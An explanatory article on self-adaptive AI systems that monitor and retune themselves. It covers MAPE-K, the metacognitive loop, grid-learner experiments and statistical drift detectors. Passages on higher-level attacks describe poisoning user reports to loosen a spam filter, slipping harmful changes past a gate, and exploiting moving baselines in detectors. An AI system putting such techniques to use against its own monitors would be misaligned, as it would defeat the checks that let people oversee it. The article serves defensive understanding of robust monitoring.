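# Narrow AI systems that monitor and retune themselves, and how robust they are

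## The parts of a system that monitors and retunes itself

A self-adaptive system is a computer system that changes its own settings while it runs, as its surroundings or performance change. Engineers usually build such a system in two layers. One layer does the system's main job, such as sorting mail, flagging malware or steering an aircraft. The other monitors how well the first is doing that job and adjusts the settings when performance drops. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) gives a classic example of a cloud platform that tracks the load from its client applications and adds or removes capacity to keep performance steady at the lowest possible cost.

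*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) gives two conditions for calling a system self-adaptive, both from the software engineer Danny Weyns. The first concerns its external behavior: it must reach its goals under change and uncertainty with little or no human help. The second concerns its internal structure, which must have two distinct parts, one that performs the task and a feedback loop that handles the adaptation. This separation matters for robustness because the feedback loop can itself fail or be attacked.

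In a narrow system, the task stays fixed. A spam filter that retunes itself still filters spam, and "self-modification" means only changing a parameter, retraining or swapping a model, or altering a setting.

### One cycle in a spam filter

A mail provider might use a filter that gives each incoming message a score between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the message is spam. Messages that score above a threshold of 0.90 go to the spam folder. Of the 100,000 messages the provider handles each day, 80,000 reach inboxes and 20,000 go to spam folders (all figures in this example are illustrative). The filter is the *base system*, the part that does the task.

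The *monitor* is a separate program that tracks the base system's outcomes or inputs and signals when they depart from expectation. A spam filter's monitor cannot directly check whether a message really was spam, so it tracks the error rate as users report it, by counting how often they report an inbox message as spam and how often they mark a message in the spam folder as "not spam".

The monitor compares these counts with a *baseline*, the record of normal behaviour. In the month after launch, users reported 1% of inbox messages as spam and rescued 0.5% of the messages in the spam folder. The designer can keep those two numbers as a fixed baseline or have the monitor recompute them continually, say over the last thirty days.

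Now spammers change their wording, and more of their mail scores below 0.90. This is *concept drift*, a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. New wording changes the data, while the relation changes when, for example, readers come to regard a newsletter they once wanted as junk. Reports of missed spam jump to 2.4% on Monday and stay there. The monitor raises an alarm only after a rate has reached twice its baseline on three consecutive days, so the alarm comes at the end of Wednesday. Those three days are the *detection delay*, the time between a real change and the alarm. During the delay, users report about 3,400 more pieces of spam than usual. A shorter wait would reduce that number, but a single odd day could then set off an alarm. Statistical detection rules make this trade-off more precisely.

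The next part after the signal is the *retuner*, which changes the base system. It can move the threshold or retrain the model on recent labelled messages. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) distinguishes an "adaptation model", which lists the parameters that may change and the constraints on them, from an "adaptation option", which is one specific new configuration. For the filter, the adaptation model might permit any threshold from 0.80 to 0.95. The retuner picks the option 0.85 because changing the threshold takes less work than retraining.

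Before the change takes effect, it must pass a *gate*, a check on proposed changes. The gate runs the filter at 0.85 over several thousand messages that staff have labelled, and rejects the new threshold if more than 1 in 1,000 legitimate messages would land in the spam folder. If the change passes, the retuner applies it and a one-week *cooldown* begins, the minimum time before the next change. The monitor keeps counting. If reports stay high, the next cycle may retrain the model. If repeated changes fail, the provider can switch to a *fallback*, a simple, trusted version of the system, such as the last filter that engineers approved themselves.

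### Autonomic computing and metacognition

Two groups of researchers developed this loop in response to different problems. IBM's concern was the labour of running software, which the company warned in 2001 had become too complex for the people who installed and tuned it, with some environments running to tens of millions of lines of code. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out IBM's answer, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. The basic unit is a "managed element", such as a printer, a database or a whole application service, coupled with an "autonomic manager" that monitors the element, analyses the observations, plans a change and executes it. All four functions draw on shared knowledge, so the model is usually called MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge.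 *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) dates the model to an IBM publication of 2005, but the 2003 article already has the diagram with all five labels.

*Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) divides the work among four functions. The monitor updates the stored knowledge. The analyser uses that knowledge to judge whether the system needs to adapt and, if it does, evaluates alternative configurations. The planner selects the best alternative and works out the steps to reach it from the current configuration, and the executor carries them out. A builder may put several of these functions in one program.

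Kephart and Chess also described an early version of the fallback. In their example, an accounting system installs an upgrade of five software modules, and minutes later automatic tests find faulty output from three of them. The system returns to its old version while another component identifies which module caused the fault and sends a report to a developer. Because the tests run after installation, the faulty modules are live for those few minutes, so the tests do not act as a gate.

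The other complaint came from artificial intelligence, where Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, called brittleness arguably the most important problem in the field. A brittle system is built for a specific task and fails completely when conditions move even slightly outside its specification. They cite a robot vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless race, that kept trying to drive through a fence its sensors did not detect. If the vehicle's software had included an expectation of forward progress, it would have detected the problem from the lack of progress, even though the sensors missed the fence.

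The "metacognitive loop" handles anomalies in three steps. The system first *notes* an anomaly, defined as a deviation from expected values or outcomes. It then *assesses* the anomaly by matching it to a stored list of types, each with its own possible responses, and chooses a response. Finally, it *guides* the response into place, which may mean correcting a single stored fact or retraining a whole module. An anomaly that matches nothing on the list gets a generic response: ask for help, try something at random, postpone, give up or ignore it. The loop can therefore help even when the cause of the trouble is unknown. *The metacognitive loop I* applies the scheme to reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn from rewards.

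The steps of the two schemes line up fairly well with each other and with the spam filter.

| In the spam filter | Part | MAPE-K | Metacognitive loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count users' reports | Monitor | Monitor | Note |
| Compare with the baseline, raise the alarm | Monitor | Analyse | Note |
| Choose between a new threshold and retraining | Retuner | Analyse, plan | Assess |
| Test the change on hand-labelled mail | Gate | No step of its own | No step of its own |
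| Apply the change | Retuner | Execute | Guide |
| Baseline, permitted changes | Stored records | Knowledge | Expectations, lists of anomalies and responses |

The gate fits poorly into MAPE-K. The analyser may verify an option before the planner selects it, but in that case the same component proposes and approves changes. Researchers have concentrated on finding good configurations. Weyns and Iftikhar argue that they often neglect the loop itself, including basic questions such as whether the executor will ever carry out the planner's plan.

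The two traditions disagree about how lasting the separation between the layers should be. Kephart and Chess expected that the line between manager and managed element might in time become merely conceptual, or disappear. Anderson and Perlis wanted every module to be trainable except the overseer that runs the loop. They thought training the overseer was an intriguing idea but left it outside their scope. An overseer that does not learn looks safer, since nobody can corrupt it by retraining it. But this protection is partial, because the lists of anomalies and responses in their design do change with experience, and false experience could corrupt them.

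### Fixed models and online learners

A fixed model has no upper layer. Diemert and Weber give the example of a delivery robot that finds its own way along city pavements with a single configuration. The robot is autonomous but not self-adaptive, because it cannot adjust its behaviour. An adaptive thermostat is self-adaptive, though it has far less autonomy. A fixed spam filter has no retuner for an attacker to manipulate, but it gets worse as spam changes, until a person replaces it.

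The other extreme is a learner that updates on every example. Gheibi and colleagues distinguish online learning, which updates the model as each piece of data arrives, from batch learning, which builds the model from the entire training set at once. An online spam filter would adjust its word weights slightly at every click on "not spam". It reacts without waiting for an alarm, so it has no detection delay. It also has no natural place for a gate, because nobody can review thousands of tiny changes a day individually. Without a separate baseline, the filter's internal state doesn't show whether it has learned well or drifted far from its starting point. The two-layer design reacts more slowly, but it allows a person or an automated check to refuse a change.

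Real systems mix these types. The base system under a monitor can be an online learner, and the upper layer can use machine learning too. Gheibi and colleagues reviewed 109 studies of learning in MAPE-style systems and found that designers used it mostly to update adaptation rules and policies and to manage resources. A retuner that learns its own rules has its own training data, which can also be corrupted.

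### Direct and higher-level attacks

A spammer can disguise a message to get it past a filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, describes a spammer who added a hidden part full of reputable web domains to his mail. The filter processed the hidden part, but the recipient never saw it. This is a *direct attack*, an attack on the base system through its ordinary inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this evasion in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attack doesn't change the filter's threshold or weights, so each disguised message has to get through on its own.

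The same spammer can manipulate the reports instead of the messages. In the example above, honest users rescue about 100 messages a day from the spam folder. Suppose the spammer controls some accounts, sends spam to them and marks 100 pieces a day as "not spam", doubling the rescue rate. After three days and 300 clicks, the monitor signals, as designed, that the filter has become too strict, and the retuner raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. From then on, all spam that scores between those two values reaches every user of the service. The gate described earlier would not stop this change, because it tests only for legitimate mail that the filter would wrongly block, and a looser filter blocks less legitimate mail as well as less spam.

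This is a *higher-level attack*, which targets the monitor, the retuner or the rule that accepts changes, and causes harm through the system's own adaptation. It is hard to spot because every part works to specification. The damage also appears in a different part of the system from the one attacked. Diemert and Weber point out, about safety in general, that the managing layer may make a bad decision but only the managed layer acts on the world. An engineer who investigates the missed spam will start with the filter, even though it is working correctly for its current settings.

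Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried this attack on Gmail, marking massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift what the filter learned. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but gives no figure for how far the filter moved. The attempts are therefore evidence that attackers think the method is worth the effort, but not that it works. In an experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a chosen victim from receiving specific messages, so attackers can use the same method to make a filter block too much.

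Both cases involve *poisoning*, which means corrupting the data that a system learns from or is retuned on. Poisoning and higher-level attacks overlap, but either can occur without the other. Corrupting a model's training data before its first release is poisoning, but not a higher-level attack, because no monitor or retuner is involved. An attacker can also carry out a higher-level attack without corrupting any training data, by provoking repeated retuning until the service becomes unstable.

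### What an attacker may be able to touch

How much damage is possible depends on which points of the loop lie within reach.

- The inputs are open to anyone who can send mail. They lead to the upper layer too, since a flood of odd messages shifts the statistics that the monitor tracks.
- Outcome reports cost little to fake wherever the public supplies them. In 2017, according to Bursztein, a group of users of the forum 4chan tried to sink the app-store ranking of CNN's app with thousands of one-star ratings.
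- Retraining data overlap with outcome reports when a user's click becomes the label on a training example. An attacker may control the message, the label or both. NIST uses the term "clean-label" poisoning where the label is out of the attacker's hands.
- Timing covers when changes happen and how often. An attacker can strike during the detection delay or the cooldown, or set off changes at bad moments. *ActivFORMS* targets systems whose surroundings change much more slowly than the system adapts, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that pace.
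- The acceptance rule decides what passes the gate. Someone who can alter the rule or its test messages, or who merely knows what it leaves out, can get a harmful change approved.

NIST classifies attacks on predictive AI by six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the data the deployed model receives, the labels, and the source code, plus query access (the ability to submit inputs and observe the outputs). The list doesn't include control of timing or of the acceptance rule, presumably because the taxonomy covers attacks on a model, not on a process that keeps changing the model.

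Query access does not change the system by itself, but it makes the other capabilities more useful. A spammer who mails his own accounts can tell when the threshold has moved by checking which messages arrive. Bursztein advises giving little feedback, delaying it, and limiting how often anyone can probe.

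## A worked case of a learner that monitors its own rewards

*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates, Chong and Perlis, 2006) describes an early test of the metacognitive loop on a program that learns to find its way around a grid of 64 squares. The system is small enough to trace each alarm from cause to effect. The grid learner is the base system, and the monitor's baseline comes from the rewards the learner has collected so far. The design has no gate and no fallback, so every response takes effect at once.

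### The learner and its grid

The base system uses Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with one value for every combination of a square and a move (up, down, left or right). This Q-value estimates how much reward the learner can collect by making that move and then continuing as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. After each move, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

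Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the square, a the move, r the reward (if any), s′ the square the learner lands on and b the best move from there. The learning rate α was 0.5, so each correction closed half the gap between the old value and the new evidence. The discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards, was 0.9. The finished table gives a policy, which is to make the move with the highest value in each square. On 5% of steps the learner moved at random instead of following the policy, which gave it a chance to find errors in the table.

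Two opposite corners of the grid held rewards, for example 25 and 5, or 10 and −10, where the negative number is a penalty. Whenever the learner reached one of these corners, it collected the reward and started again from a random empty square. It had 10,000 steps to learn the grid. At step 10,001 the team changed both rewards, then let the learner run for another 10,000 steps. They tried 22 kinds of change and ran each 20 times. The performance score was the learner's average reward per step, divided by the average an ideal policy would earn in the same grid.

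A standard Q-learner can recover from such a change without a monitor because it never stops correcting its table, but recovery may take a long time. The team graded each change on a scale from 0 to 8. They gave up to four points based on how many squares now had a different best direction, three if a penalty became a reward, and one if a reward became a penalty. Swapping 19 and 21 scores 0, while swapping 10 and −10 scores 8. The standard learner did worse as the score rose, with a correlation of −0.85. Some of that correlation comes from the design of the scale, because the team gave extra weight to changes they expected to slow a Q-learner down.

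### From a simple monitor to a graded one

The "simple" monitor had one rule. If the learner failed to get the expected reward three times in a row, the retuner threw out the whole policy and learning restarted from scratch.

This rule was slow to trigger after a swap of 10 and −10, the case where the learner's policy is most wrong. The learner walks to the corner that used to pay 10, takes the penalty once or twice, and then stays away. It also avoids the other corner, which held a penalty during training and now holds the only positive reward. The third unexpected reward therefore comes only when a run of random moves or a lucky starting square brings the learner into one of the corners.

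To shorten it, the team built a "sensitive" monitor that also recorded an anomaly when the learner took three times as long as expected to reach a reward, or when the average reward per step dropped to 85% of its expected value. Three anomalies still triggered a new policy. This monitor reacted faster to large changes, but it overreacted to minor fluctuations, and some learners went through three or four policies in one run even though the rewards had changed only once. It probably overreacted because the time between rewards varies by chance, depending on the random starting square and the random moves. Reward amounts in this grid never vary by chance, so an unexpected amount always means a real change.

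Next the team kept the sensitive monitor but gave the retuner a milder response, which left the policy in place and raised the share of random moves from 5% to 80%. In the "steady" version the share stayed at 80% for 2,000 steps, and in the "decaying" version it fell evenly back to 5% over the same period.

The "sophisticated" monitor chose between the mild and the drastic response. It gave every anomaly a score from 1 to 4:

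- A long wait or a low average scored 2.
- A penalty that had become a reward scored 4. A reward that had become a penalty scored 4 if it had been better than average, and 2 otherwise.
- A better-than-average reward that had shrunk by more than a quarter scored 3.
- Any other unexpected amount scored 1.

After three anomalies, the monitor added up the scores. If the total exceeded 7, the retuner discarded the policy. Otherwise it added a tenth of the total to the exploration rate, so that a total of 3 raised random moves from 5% to 35%, and let the rate decay over 2,000 steps. To damp its responses, the monitor ignored repeated signals about long waits or low averages within 50 steps of each other. It also had a cooldown of 2,000 steps between responses, which gave the last change time to work.

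| Version | Average over all steps after the change | Average over the last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning, no monitor | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | 0.545 | not reported |
| Sensitive | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated | 0.567 | not reported |

The sophisticated monitor beat the standard learner by 7% in relative terms, and the simple and sensitive ones beat it by about 3%. These gains are modest, and the averages have no error margins. The ranking also depends on how long the environment stays the same after a change. Steady exploration came last over the full 10,000 steps because the learner spent 2,000 of them moving mostly at random, but by the end it had the best score of the four versions for which a figure was reported. It might have ranked first overall if the changes had been further apart.

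The grid is also unusually easy to monitor. It has only 64 squares, its rewards are free of noise, and each run contains exactly one change, which arrives after the learner has settled. The team chose a simple world because they assumed that recovery only gets harder as a task becomes more complex. That is a reasonable argument that the problem is common, but it doesn't show that the same monitors would solve it in a larger system, where noise would produce many more false alarms. The scores also don't measure how well the monitor would withstand an attack, because nobody was trying to mislead it.

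### When monitoring helps and when it hurts

The simple monitor's advantage over the standard learner grew with the size of the change (correlation 0.79). After a large change, the old table is worse than an empty one because squares near a former reward keep their high values for a while. The learner keeps moving towards a corner that now carries a penalty, and it has to unlearn those values one correction at a time, which starting again avoids.

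Starting again after a small change is a mistake. When the rewards of 19 and 21 trade places, the old routes remain nearly as good, and the standard learner barely needs to adjust. But the simple monitor counts three unexpected rewards and discards a policy that was almost right, so its learner does much worse than the standard one until it has relearned the grid.

Grading the change may not fix this, because the grade can only reflect rewards the learner has encountered. Suppose the rewards go from 10 and −10 to 15 and 35. The learner keeps walking to its usual corner, where it now collects 15 instead of 10. Under the published rules, each unexpected increase scores 1, so three of them total 3 and lead to the mild response. The other corner has gone from a penalty of 10 to a reward of 35, but this change doesn't enter the score because the policy avoids that corner. The simple monitor would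 discard the policy after the same three surprises and start again from an empty table, which has no bias against the other corner. Indirect signs don't help the sophisticated monitor much either, because three long waits or low averages total only 6, which never exceeds the threshold.

This is why the sophisticated monitor sometimes did worse than the sensitive one after large changes, especially those that turned a penalty into a reward or the reverse. Reports differ on how it compared with having no monitor. In the 2006 article, it matched or beat the standard learner in every case. Anderson and Perlis, describing the same experiment a year earlier, mention that it sometimes did worse than the standard learner after mid-sized changes, as do Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues in *The Metacognitive Loop*, a later paper from the same group. The safest reading is that the sophisticated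 monitor did better on average but not in every case.

### The condition for a net gain

*The metacognitive loop I* turns these results into a general condition. Monitoring improves performance when

D × V > F × I

D is the number of true detections over some period, and V is the average value of responding to one. F is the number of false alarms, and I is the average performance lost to an unnecessary response. V and I are each measured as the area between two curves of performance over time, one with the response and one without it. Missed changes have no separate term, but they reduce D.

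The spam filter from the previous section can illustrate this. All the numbers below are invented, and they count misfiled messages over one year.

| Case | D | V | F | I | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious monitor | 6 | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | +20,000 |
| More sensitive monitor | 8 | 10,000 | 50 | 2,000 | −20,000 |
| More sensitive monitor, milder response | 8 | 7,000 | 50 | 500 | +31,000 |
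| Cautious monitor in a quiet year | 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 | −30,000 |

The more sensitive monitor catches two more real changes but does more harm than good, because it also raises 30 more false alarms. A milder response makes it worthwhile again, even though each true detection then brings less benefit. The quiet year is the least intuitive case, because the monitor works as well as before. Real changes have become rare, while false alarms keep coming at the same rate. A monitor that helps in a turbulent setting can therefore do net harm in a calm one, and an attacker who can provoke false alarms can make it harmful in any setting.

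V is also hard to measure outside a laboratory. Anderson's team could put a monitored and an unmonitored learner through the same change and compare them. A mail provider that retunes its filter can't make that comparison unless it leaves some of its traffic on the old settings.

The article also adjusts for the resources the monitor uses, by dividing performance by resources used and multiplying by a constant for the relative worth of performance and resources. This doesn't work as intended, because the constant is the same for a monitored and an unmonitored system and so can't change which ranks higher. Subtracting the monitor's resource use from the net gain is simpler and gives a sensible answer. The adjustment hardly matters for the grid learner, since its monitor needed almost no extra computation.

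Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar calculation into the retuner. Their Q-learner tracks its total reward over a window of recent episodes. It keeps the current total, the best total so far, and the total from when it was first learning. It restarts only if it expects to collect more reward that way in the time left. Suppose these totals are 60, 100 and 30 (again invented). With three windows left, carrying on would yield 180, while restarting would yield 30 during relearning and then 100 twice, or 230, so the learner restarts. With one window left, it would get 60 by carrying on and 30 by restarting, so it keeps its policy.

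They compared this learner with one that restarts on a fixed schedule. The new learner cut regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible policy, by 45% in a task designed to be hard to explore, with sudden changes, and by 74% in randomly generated environments. Much of the improvement came from avoiding unnecessary restarts. But the figures combine two changes, because the new learner also kept part of its old table at each restart, using advance knowledge of how much the environment could change. Few real systems would have that knowledge. The tests were also small, with five runs per trial, and the team notes that one can construct environments where the fixed schedule does better.

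### Checking the places a policy avoids

The calculation by Nonaka and colleagues relies on the learner's own reward, so, like the sophisticated monitor, it misses any change that leaves that reward intact, such as a better option appearing somewhere the learner no longer goes. In 2006 Anderson's team suggested fixing this by making the learner revisit particular squares, or perhaps all of them, regardless of its policy, but they did not test the idea.

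*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) presents a design for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. The design has three separate modules: a change detector, a schedule of forced exploration and an ordinary bandit algorithm. The schedule makes the learner try each action in a chosen set, then returns control to the algorithm for a longer stretch, and repeats. If the exploration frequency is 0.05, one step in twenty is forced exploration. A higher frequency shortens the delay in detecting a change but gives up more reward while nothing is changing.

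*DARLING* (2026) extends the idea to learners that move between states, as the grid learner does. At regular intervals, the learner chooses its actions at random for one round. The detector separately tracks the rewards each action brings and where each action leads, so it can catch a change in either. When it raises an alarm, the learner restarts.

Forced exploration is only an option where a bad action does little harm. A mail provider can deliver a few suspected spam messages to see how users react, but an autopilot can't try random rudder movements. *The metacognitive loop I* acknowledges that random actions can be disastrous in some environments, but argues that monitoring matters even more there, because a system with a fixed policy won't correct itself.

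### Tests beyond small tables

All the learners so far store their knowledge in tables or simple records. Haidarian and colleagues wanted a monitor that engineers could attach to almost any system. Their module receives a list of expectations from the host system. When an expectation is violated, the module uses linked probability networks to infer the kind of anomaly, its probable cause and which response is worth trying, then suggests that response to the host. If the expectation is violated again, the module lowers its estimate of how well that response works and tries another.

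One pilot study attached the module to a program that plays Bolo, a tank game. The program had no plan for hostile gun emplacements, and the first one it met destroyed its tank. The module compared this failure with earlier successes and found that only emplacements with intact armour had destroyed the tank. It then ranked the available actions by how likely they were to reduce armour, and tried them until it found that shooting worked. This goes well beyond choosing between two fixed responses, but it is a single success, with no failure rate or comparison across many games.

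Evidence on neural networks is more recent and fairly weak. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, added a monitor to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved 23 well-performing versions of a network during training. They then continued training each one, with and without the monitor, while randomly reversing some of the signals that tell the network which actions were better than expected. Performance dropped, sometimes catastrophically. When the monitor detected a large enough fall in reward between updates, it cut the learning rate by 15% so that bad updates would do less damage.

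The abstract claims significantly fewer late training failures. In the main comparison, however, the monitored learner had the higher final reward in 13 of 23 cases and the better recovery in 12. A fair coin would give at least 13 heads in 23 tosses about one time in three, so this is hardly evidence of an effect. The monitored learner recovered better in six of eight moderate collapses, but in only four of eleven mild ones. This pattern resembles the 2006 result, in which intervening after a small disturbance did more harm than good, but the groups are too small to be conclusive.

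The monitor they tested also differs from the one they proposed. Their theory uses the variability of the network's own prediction errors, which they recommend because it doesn't depend on reliable outside feedback. The experiments use changes in reward instead, so a corrupted reward signal would affect both the monitor and the learner.

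## How the monitor decides that something has changed

A monitor has to distinguish real change from random variation. Users' spam reports rise and fall from day to day even when spammers do nothing new. The rule in the first section, which raises an alarm after three days at twice the baseline, accounts for this only roughly. Statisticians have more precise rules, but every rule depends on what the monitor can observe.

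### What the monitor can observe

The most direct signal is the base system's error rate, which requires the correct answer for each decision. These answers often arrive late. A mail provider may hear about missed spam within hours, but a bank can wait months to learn whether a borrower repays. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, call this wait "verification delay" and consider error monitoring impractical where it is long. A detector can't count errors until it has the answers, so the wait adds to the detection delay. Correct answers can also be expensive, such as when an expert has to inspect every case.

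The monitor can use the base system's own confidence, which is available immediately and takes no extra work to obtain. If spammers adopt new wording, more messages may get middling scores, which suggests that the spam filter is less confident in its decisions. This signal fails when the filter assigns high confidence to wrong decisions. It also misses changes in the correct answers. A fixed filter computes its score from the message alone, so if readers come to regard a familiar newsletter as junk, the newsletter's score stays the same.

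A monitor can also track only the inputs, such as the length of messages or the words in them. This needs no correct answers either, but it too can miss changes in which answers are correct. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain*, reserve the term "concept drift" for changes in the relation between inputs and answers, and call changes in the inputs "data drift". They point out that many methods described as concept drift detectors check only the inputs, so they detect concept drift only when data drift happens at the same time.

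Cerqueira's team measured how large this gap is. They shuffled each of seven real datasets to remove any existing change, then introduced a known change at a random point. They ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of real changes detected). A perfect detector scores 1. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, scored 0.98 when the team abruptly scrambled the order of the input features, the best result of all. It scored 0 when they changed the correct label of one class and left the inputs alone.

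ABCD(X) also scored only 0.02 when the team removed every example in which one feature was above its median, even though this does change the inputs. The detector works with a compressed encoding of the inputs, and each remaining example probably still looked normal on its own. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) gives a related case, in which a test that examines each feature separately misses a change in how the features vary together.

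Error monitoring can miss a change in the inputs that doesn't immediately affect performance, as Khan and Sadaoui (2026) note in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*. Where resources allow, a designer therefore tracks both inputs and errors, using input monitoring as an early warning and a sample of correct answers to check for errors.

### Four detectors

Suppose that staff at the mail provider check 1,000 random inbox messages a day and normally find 10 pieces of missed spam, an error rate of 1%. (The figures in this example are again illustrative.)

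**Control chart.** Factories have long used control charts to catch faulty production. The monitor raises an alarm when

x > μ + k × σ

where x is today's error count, μ is the baseline average, σ is the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) and k is a number the designer chooses, often 3. A full chart also has a lower limit, μ − k × σ. Most error monitors leave it out because a drop in errors needs no repair, although a broken reporting channel would produce one too. With 1,000 messages and an error rate of 1%, σ is about 3.1, so the limit is 19.4 and the alarm sounds at 20 errors.

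The chart checks each day's errors separately. It would almost certainly catch a jump to 30 errors on the first day. But if the average rose to 15, only about one day in eight would have 20 or more errors. A common variant, the exponentially weighted moving average, applies the limit to a running average z. Each day, z becomes (1 − λ) × z + λ × x, where x is that day's error count. Khan and Sadaoui cite a recommended λ of 0.2. A higher λ makes z respond faster to recent errors but also makes it more sensitive to noise.

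**CUSUM.** The cumulative sum adds up small excesses from one day to the next:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − μ − a)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance a is how far a day's errors may exceed the baseline μ before they increase S. With μ = 10, a = 2 and h = 10, the monitor subtracts 12 from each day's count and adds the result to S. In the sequence below, the true average rises from 10 to 15 at the start of day 5.

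| Day | Errors found | Errors − 12 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 14 | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 16 | +4 | 9 |
| 8 | 15 | +3 | 12, alarm |

CUSUM raises the alarm after four days at the higher rate. The control chart never does, because no single day reaches 20. The slightly bad third day has no lasting effect, because the fourth cancels it. Without the floor at zero, a long good spell would build up a large negative sum, which new errors would have to cancel before they could trigger an alarm.

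The allowance sets the smallest rise that CUSUM reliably detects. If the average went from 10 to 11, the monitor would still subtract 12 each day and the sum would tend to fall, so an alarm would come only by chance. The Page-Hinkley test, which appears in several comparisons below, is closely related to CUSUM.

**DDM.** The Drift Detection Method works on single decisions instead of daily counts. It tracks p, the share of errors among all t decisions so far, and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It also stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest. There are two alarm levels:

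- Warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- Drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

A warning typically tells the system to start saving recent examples, so that the retuner has fresh data if the drift level follows.

The longer the error rate has been stable, the more slowly DDM detects a change. After 10,000 checked messages at an error rate of 1%, s is about 0.1 percentage points and the drift level is about 1.3%. If the true error rate then rises to 1.5%, the old results hold the overall average down, and DDM needs about 7,600 more messages to reach that level, which takes about eight days at 1,000 messages a day. If the stable period had lasted for 100,000 messages, it would take about fifteen days. A later version called RDDM discards old results, and Khan and Sadaoui report that it generally detects more changes than DDM, and detects them earlier.

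**ADWIN.** Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a detector that chooses for itself how much history to keep. ADWIN stores a window of recent values. After each new value, it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. It raises an alarm if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) )

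Here n is the number of values in the whole window, δ sets the sensitivity, and 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new, where n_old and n_new are the lengths of the two parts. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part.

With δ = 0.002, the averages must differ by about 12 percentage points if each part has 1,000 values, but 4 points are enough if each has 10,000. The window grows while nothing changes, which lets ADWIN detect smaller differences, and it shrinks after a change, so outdated values stop counting. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how fast the world will change. However, the baseline moves with the data, which a patient attacker can exploit.

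Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on both false alarms and missed changes. If the average stays constant, the chance of a false alarm at any one step is at most δ. Because this limit applies to each step separately, a monitor that runs the test after each of a million messages could still raise many false alarms. The formula above also needs a lot of data when errors are rare. Confirming a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take almost 900,000 messages in each part. Common implementations use a tighter formula that accounts for the variance of the data.

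*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift in Data Streams* (2023) notes that ADWIN accepts any real number as input. It can therefore track a model's confidence as well as its errors. If it tracks only confidence, it can't detect changes that leave confidence unaffected, and a better statistical rule couldn't either.

### How the threshold trades false alarms for delay

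Each of these detectors has a setting that controls how much evidence it requires. The setting is k in the control chart, h in CUSUM, the multiple of s_min in DDM, and δ in ADWIN. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay. The approximate figures below are for the CUSUM example, assuming that the daily counts vary only by chance.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise from 10 to 15 |
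|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 5 weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| 10 | about 8 months | about 4 days |
| 20 | more than 20 years | 7 to 8 days |

The detection delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Raising the threshold from 10 to 20 adds three or four days to the delay and removes almost all false alarms. The delay also depends on the detector. A control chart with k = 3 gives a false alarm about every ten months, close to the rate for CUSUM with a threshold of 10, but takes about eight days to detect the same rise, twice as long as CUSUM.

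In real data, errors usually cluster around weekends, holidays and large spam campaigns, so the counts vary more than chance alone would explain, and false alarms are much more frequent than such a table predicts. As in the grid experiment, the best threshold also depends on how common real changes are and how much harm an unnecessary response does.

The base system also affects the trade-off. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran the same detectors on the errors of different classifiers, using an artificial data stream with gradual changes.

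| Detector | Classifier | Examples between false alarms | Delay in examples | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Naive Bayes | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| CUSUM | Naive Bayes | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| DDM | Naive Bayes | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| ADWIN | Hoeffding tree | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| CUSUM | Hoeffding tree | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| DDM | Hoeffding tree | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

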